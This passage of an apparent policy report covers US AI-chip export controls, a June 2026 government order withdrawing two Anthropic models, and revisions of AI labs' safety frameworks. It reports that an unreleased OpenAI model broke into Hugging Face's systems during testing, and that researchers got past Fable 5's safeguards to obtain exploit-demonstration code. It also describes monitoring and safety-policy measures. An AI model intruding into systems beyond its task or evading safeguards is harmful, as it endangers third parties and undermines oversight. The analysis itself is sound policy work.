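| Licence exception | Yes, when BIS removes or narrows one | Yes, when BIS creates or widens one |
| Presumption of denial or approval | Yes | Yes |
| Interim final rule | Yes | Yes |
| "Is informed" letter | Yes | No; officials must withdraw the letter or grant licences |
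| Licence for a particular sale | No | Yes |
| Announcement that BIS will not enforce a rule | No | Yes, but the rule stays on the books |

Even when the government can tighten and loosen a rule equally quickly, tightening usually has an effect sooner. A new licence requirement stops shipments as soon as the exporter obeys it. A looser review policy leads to a sale only if a company applies, officials grant the licence, the customer still wants the chips and the customer's government allows their import.

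### From the first chip rule to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and its limits on the chips themselves applied two weeks later. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China that stayed just within the limits, and BIS redrew them in October 2023. The revision took effect on 16 November, a month after BIS made it public, and the 2022 controls stayed in force until then, according to the National Law Review. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls again, taking effect on 2 December 2024, three days before its official publication.

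In its last full week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have regulated chip exports worldwide. As Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, 18 allies faced almost no limits, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia could not buy advanced chips. Most other countries had a cap, which could rise if buyers met security standards or the country's government reached an understanding with Washington. The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, but exempted open weights.

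The Diffusion Rule also loosened some controls by creating three new licence exceptions. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

By then the new administration had tightened the controls on China. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for Chinese customers, to stay within the 2023 limits. The government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely (Nvidia, 2025).

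The government reversed course within months. It began issuing H20 licences for approved Chinese buyers in July, Fortune (2025) reported. In August, the administration announced that it would take 15 percent of the proceeds, but later that month Nvidia said no regulation had yet put this into law.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. The rule took effect on publication, on 15 January 2026. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders. They could ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips first.

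The looser policy covered only end users located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, officials still started from a presumption of denial.

| Change | Direction | Announced | Took effect | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule | Tightening | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 (chip limits) | 14 |
| 2023 revision | Tightening | 17 October 2023 | 16 November 2023 | 30 |
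| December 2024 revision | Tightening | 2 December 2024 | Same day | 0 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tightening | 13 January 2025 | Compliance due 15 May 2025, but BIS never enforced it | 122 |
| H20 licence requirement | Tightening | 9 April 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| Decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Loosening | 13 May 2025 | Same day | 0 |
| H200 review policy | Loosening | 8 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 38 |
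| November 2026 rule | Mostly tightening | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 3 |

Apart from the Diffusion Rule, every change took effect within six weeks, whether it tightened or loosened the controls. By comparison, a delegated act under the AI Act usually has to wait at least three months for objections. These figures exclude the time officials spent deciding, which outsiders cannot measure and may have been much longer. Eight changes are also too few to show that one direction is reliably faster.

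### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed its newest rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on publication three days later, two months before the public comment period closes on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. The power to start a change is therefore less concentrated in BIS than the regulations suggest.

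The rule's main target is remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad instead of buying chips. BIS had taken the position in 2009 and 2014 that export controls did not cover such services, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly works around that position by controlling the chips. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to firms headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Firms whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries also count.

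Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The H200 is about half as fast at 16-bit operations. Training at 40 percent of that 16-bit speed, 760 H200s would need slightly more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. So the rule leaves Chinese companies some remote computing, but much less than they would need to train leading models quickly.

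The rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several of them. However, it exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). BIS gave three days' notice before changing the rules for the chips that much of this investment depends on.

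Some companies have longer to adjust. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". Companies with shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days, subject to conditions.

### Two dates for the end of the Diffusion Rule

The government acted twice to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, so accounts of the date differ. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS removed most of the text only on 19 November 2026, as part of the new rule. The removal loosened the law on paper by deleting the control on model weights, but also tightened it by deleting several licence exceptions.

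The announcement took effect immediately but left companies unsure of their duties for 18 months. Morrison Foerster points out that parts of the Diffusion Rule had restated or reinforced earlier guidance, and it was unclear whether those parts still applied. It was also unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to buy advanced chips. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did.

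Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences, though Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported that lawyers saw the May guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. If the lawyers are right, the law already prohibited these purchases, but some sellers may not have known.

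A promise not to enforce a rule is also a weak form of loosening. Until November 2026, officials could have started enforcing the Diffusion Rule as quickly as they had decided not to, so a company planning a data centre to run for ten years could not safely assume the rule was gone.

### Chips already sold

The H20 restriction shows that a government can quickly withdraw a permission without undoing most of its effects. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the government imposed the licence requirement, and The Decoder reports that it had to forgo another $2.5 billion in planned shipments. The requirement did not recover the chips Nvidia had already sold. According to a group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The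 group thought this probably broke existing controls, but a new licence requirement for exports would not stop Tencent from using chips it already had.

The November 2026 rule gives the United States some influence over chips it has already allowed to be exported. It covers later transfers and changes in use, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips lawfully may therefore need a licence before renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company. The rule relies on the threat of cutting off future supplies, so it works best on owners who want to keep buying American chips. It does little about chips inside China, whose owners may not expect further deliveries. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote access can be contested.

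A chip sale is still easier to contain than a release of open weights, because buyers can't copy chips the way they can copy weights. If the government stops exports after 100,000 chips, the buyers have only those 100,000. The chips also wear out, and newer ones outperform them.

But better algorithms can make an old chip more useful over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the compute-threshold example, a buyer can do with 1,000 chips in 2026 what would have taken 9,000 in 2024. Officials who approve a sale based on what the chips can do today may therefore underestimate what the buyer will do with them later.

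### Sales that may not come back

Restrictions can have lasting effects too. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, long argued that export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, according to another Fortune article (2025). In April 2025, seven Republican senators similarly warned that the Diffusion Rule would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. If they are right, lifting a restriction will not restore the sales that companies would have made without it.

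Events after the government loosened the controls give this argument some support. By May 2026, BIS had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). In November, ten months after the rule changed, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still included no revenue from data-centre chips in China, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes.

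These facts do not show that the earlier restrictions caused the loss. The Chinese government may want its companies to buy domestic chips whatever Washington does, and uncertainty about future American supplies probably strengthens that wish. Beijing's reluctance also does not show that Chinese chips are good enough. If they were, Chinese companies would have less reason to rent American chips in other countries, and US officials would have had less reason to write the November rule. Huang also had a commercial interest in the argument, although Nvidia has grown quickly without the Chinese market. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

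In the two-period example from earlier, suppose that withdrawing a dangerous permission prevents only half of the later damage, because half of the chips in use by then were sold before the withdrawal. Starting with the permission is then worth 7, compared with 8 for a ban that the government can lift without lasting effects. But if lifting the ban brings back less than seven-eighths of the benefit, because some buyers have turned to other suppliers, the permission is worth more. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that even a fairly small permanent loss of customers can matter when the choice is otherwise close.

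Whether controls are worth a permanent loss of sales depends largely on how much harm the chips could do. The loss might be justified if American chips would let a rival build a dangerous military system years earlier. Blocking chips that are little better than what the buyer can already get elsewhere would add little security for the same loss.

### Proposals to make loosening harder

Some members of Congress want to change the law so that the controls are harder to loosen than to tighten. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress 30 days to review licences for advanced chips bound for China and a chance to block them, much as it can review large arms sales. BIS could still tighten the controls without waiting for Congress.

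The bill would probably delay sales more often than it stopped them. Both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution to block a licence, and the president, whose own officials had approved the sale, could veto it. Overriding the veto would require a two-thirds majority in each chamber. But the review would force officials to defend a licence in public before the chips left the country, while the sale could still be stopped.

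The SAFE CHIPS Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse licences to sell China chips more powerful than those it could already buy. During that period, officials could tighten the controls but not loosen them.

A fixed limit like this also becomes stricter relative to the best available chips as those chips improve. A chip that would give a Chinese company a large advantage at the start of the 30 months might give it little by the end, but officials could not approve the sale even if they concluded it was harmless. Congress would have to pass another law to correct this.

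## What did the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models show?

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, its quickest tool for tightening export controls, to restrict access to AI models for the first time. Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer within hours, and the department lifted the restrictions 18 days later. The case is a useful test of the claim that bans on AI should be quick to impose.

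### From the executive order to the shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of hacking ability. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

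This disclaimer only stops officials from reading a licensing power into that one section. The order leaves government departments' existing powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was offered only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

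The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restrictions were to last "until further notice".

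Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

### What Anthropic agreed to

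The department loosened the ban in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). He also exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but his letter did not mention Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first, to users the government had approved.

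On 30 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

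In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of serious misuse or ways around the safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so not all of it was a new concession.

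Using the four measures of revisability from the start, the ban was much easier to impose than to lift.

| | Imposing the ban | Lifting the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the change | Lutnick, by letter | Lutnick, by two letters, after daily talks with Anthropic |
| Who had to agree | Nobody outside the government | In practice Anthropic, which had to accept commitments |
| Evidence | None in the letter | A finding that safeguards were adequate, after government tests |
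| Time | About 90 minutes to comply | 14 days for approved users of Mythos 5, 18 days for everyone else |

### How dangerous was the flaw?

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how much this mattered.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. In Sacks's account, Anthropic put keeping a consumer product on sale ahead of safety.

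Anthropic called the flaw narrow. The Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that demonstrated an attack. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

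Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the government published no evidence and the tests came from the company whose product was at stake. But the two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers may have obtained only what attackers could get elsewhere, while officials may have feared that someone would soon get much further. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. But Anthropic says no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's hacking abilities, either before its release or by 30 June.

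Anthropic then trained a new filter that stops the reported method in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the need to keep the models offline for 18 days is less clear.

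The flaw in Fable 5 may not have been the only concern. Semafor reported that US officials also worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern could justify limiting who received Mythos 5, but it does not explain banning every foreign user from Fable 5.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The Commerce Department can require a licence for exports, but a foreign customer of Anthropic never receives the model itself. The customer sends a question over the internet, and the model answers it from Anthropic's servers.

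Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the department's authority plausible but thought it depended on what the government was controlling. A model's weights fit the export rules best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. The rules also cover information "necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which might include answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. To ban all foreign use on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was in dispute.

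Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg had published the letter, is more sceptical. Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole, without identifying any dangerous answers or the controlled items they might help someone build. The government's case therefore depended on treating access as a "release" of technology. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology. Fable 5's users never see its weights or source code.

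The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rules exclude object code. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than that reconstruction, which the essay does not establish.

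The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises other difficulties. BIS had earlier advised that remote access was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but he restricted users from every country. Mayer Brown does think the public record supports the finding that foreign military-intelligence services might misuse the models.

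If the government's reading is right, officials can withdraw any American model that runs on its developer's servers by sending a letter; otherwise, they need a new law. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The department lifted the order a week later, but a ban this short can do most of its damage before a court decides whether it was lawful.

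### Was it right to act so quickly?

The case for quick bans is that a hacking tool can do a lot of harm while officials consult the public. The Commerce Department stopped public access to Fable 5 three days after its release. Few companies could have come to depend on it by then, so withdrawing it probably caused less disruption than it would have a year later. The order also worked, because the models ran on Anthropic's servers and the company could switch them off everywhere.

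Officials don't need proof of danger to justify a short ban. Suppose a serious cyberattack would do 50 times as much harm as the shutdown. The ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than 2 percentage points. It may well have done so if Sacks was right about the flaw, but it prevented almost nothing if Anthropic was right that attackers could have used other models. So even with a low standard of proof, officials still have to consider what else an attacker could use.

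No published standard required them to ask that. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic had no hearing before it had to comply and no stated way to appeal. The shutdown disrupted its customers' businesses, and they had no say in it.

Lutnick's June letters also set no clear condition for lifting the ban. Fortune (2026) carried a report that US officials had privately told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once the company addressed their security concerns. This gave Anthropic a goal, but other companies could not learn from it how to keep their own models on the market.

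The lack of a standard mattered more because the government was already in conflict with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that the administration was motivated less by alarm about the model than by a desire to hurt a company it disliked. The order does not prove this, and the Amazon report gave officials a real reason to look into the model. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the decision was sincere or vindictive, and rival companies could reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the administration mattered as much as safety.

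Defenders of quick bans can reply that nobody can write a detailed standard for an unforeseen danger. This is a good reason to give officials some discretion over when to act, but it does not explain why they could not say afterwards what they had found and what would satisfy them. Officials were justified in keeping the flaw itself secret, because publishing it could have helped attackers, but they could have shown the evidence to a judge or to Congress in private. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two members of Congress from each party proposed a classified briefing as one option. They also asked what criteria the department would use to lift the ban and whether it had tested other models against the same standard.

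The Commerce Department's spokesman said the government had resolved the problem in "just two weeks". Eighteen days is short compared with the year or more that the EU needs to change a ban, but no rule required the department to act within that time. If the talks had failed, the same letter could have kept the models offline indefinitely.

### Keeping the power but limiting its use

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay published days before the order that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, the company called for a transparent statutory process and rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a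 defined process.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the most detailed proposal. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It suggests a temporary power to restrict models, combined with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. These safeguards need not delay a ban, because all of them can operate after it starts. Requiring an independent assessment before a ban would delay it, but the assessment could instead be required only for keeping the ban in place.

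The Commerce Department could adopt some remedies without a new law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recommends public guidance on the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to face the same treatment. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control based on technical thresholds, so that every developer knows which models concern the government. Such a control would reduce favouritism, but a fixed threshold could go out of date, like the compute thresholds in the EU and California.

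Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating the severity of flaws in a model's safeguards. Their draft scale rates a flaw by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to exploit, and how easily people can find it. A flaw that gives attackers only what weaker models already offer would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale could give officials a common basis for deciding when to act, but a developer should not be the only one scoring its own model.

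### What followed

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly eased the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked it to do so, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI had received no public order, but it had just seen the government ban two Anthropic models. The administration cleared a wider release by 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result de facto licensing and complained that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know the requirements for approval.

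The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August. Three days later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to Fortune, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state-of-the-art and pose national-security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest companies.

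Secrecy also makes it impossible to judge how easily the framework can be revised. Officials could tighten or loosen it without outsiders noticing, and a company that had not seen the text could not tell whether officials had treated it differently from a rival. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

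It is also unclear how independent the government's testers are. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political staff can influence the tests, a government assessment protects less against favouritism than the independent assessment Amodei had in mind.

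The framework also leaves out open-weight models. A check before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them afterward. The models that do get early review are easier to withdraw later.

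## Who can loosen an AI company's own safety policy?

An AI company can loosen its frontier safety policy about as easily as the Commerce Department lifted its ban on Anthropic's models. Its leaders don't need a legislative vote or a public comment period, but they do have to face employees, customers and, increasingly, regulators who read the new version.

Most of these policies are if-then rules. If a model has capability X, the company must delay training or release until safeguard Y is in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

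An if-then commitment is a ban with a built-in condition for lifting it. Suppose a policy forbids the release of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, unless filters block the dangerous answers. Once the filters work, the ban ends without an amendment. The rule also applies to models built after the company wrote it, which is useful when capabilities advance faster than legislation.

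The same company writes the rule, tests the model and judges the safeguard. It can therefore avoid the ban without building the required safeguard, by concluding that the model falls below the rule's threshold, accepting a weaker safeguard, or rewriting the policy.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could, for example, help people make dangerous weapons. The company left the higher levels largely undefined. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

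Anthropic's board had to approve any change to its safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, but consultation does not give the Trust a veto. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The procedure is the same for tightening and loosening the policy, and no outsider has to agree to either.

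The policy also had an escape clause from the start. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the clause considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if that happened.

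Anthropic's change log (2026) records other adjustments. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished some tests three days late, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed the range of threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new text excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

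Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. It removed the language that implied a pause and moved the most demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

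In return, Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a risk report. The roadmap lists safety goals that the company will grade itself on but does not promise to meet. The risk reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the danger rivals already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The company also promised to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

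Four smaller updates followed in less than five months. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. On 26 May, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", and changed how it reports on individual models between risk reports. It is unclear from that description whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with each small update, so readers can compare the texts, but its log lists no such copy for version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, appears to be the latest.

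### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared versions of the prospectus and found that the company had based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

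Under the policy, an expected doubling is enough to trigger the rule. This is sensible, because a company that waited for proof would act only after the research had sped up, but it leaves a great deal to judgment. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR thought this public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. A difference of 0.03 could therefore decide whether the rule applied. Outsiders can't check the November decision, because Anthropic kept some of its forecasts for future models out of METR's published assessment.

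Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, described the decision as activating part of the policy. The decision did not stop any training. At this threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for threats from human or AI insiders. It had already met one of the goals, an automated method for finding ways around its filters, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

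Reaching this level of capability would have required far more of the company under the old policy. Staff generally understood that policy to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers, or pausing if that proved impossible.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides.

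The same version introduced a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. This clause is harder to invoke than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which a rival could trigger just by being on track to pass a threshold.

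In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the safeguards its framework required. By 1 September, OpenAI had classified Astra as its first Critical model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

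OpenAI went beyond the framework in some respects. During testing, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also introduced monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

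In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. Journalists, including Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite. The measures OpenAI announced all tighten its practice, but it published no draft of the new framework and set no date for one. Until the measures are in the framework, OpenAI can drop them without amending it.

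Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, ties safeguards to "critical capability levels". In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

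| Revision | Main tightening | Main loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Closer tracking of gaps in testing | Tests every six months instead of three; wider escape clause |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | None apparent |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | None apparent | More insiders outside the ASL-3 security standard |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports, roadmap, unconditional ASL-3 protections | No implied pause; strictest security only a recommendation |
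| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | None apparent | Narrower reading of the AI research threshold, which Anthropic calls a clarification |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | More power for the Trust over outside review | None apparent |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: revised weapons threshold | Unclear, for the same reason |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards reports to support release decisions | Clause on rivals; persuasion no longer a tracked risk |
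| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Measures against deceptive models | Adoption may depend on rivals |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Manipulation threshold; reviews of some internal use | None apparent |

Companies have tightened their policies about as often as they have loosened them, but some changes matter more than others. Dropping the pause probably matters more than several additions to what Anthropic publishes.

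### Karnofsky's case for revisable commitments

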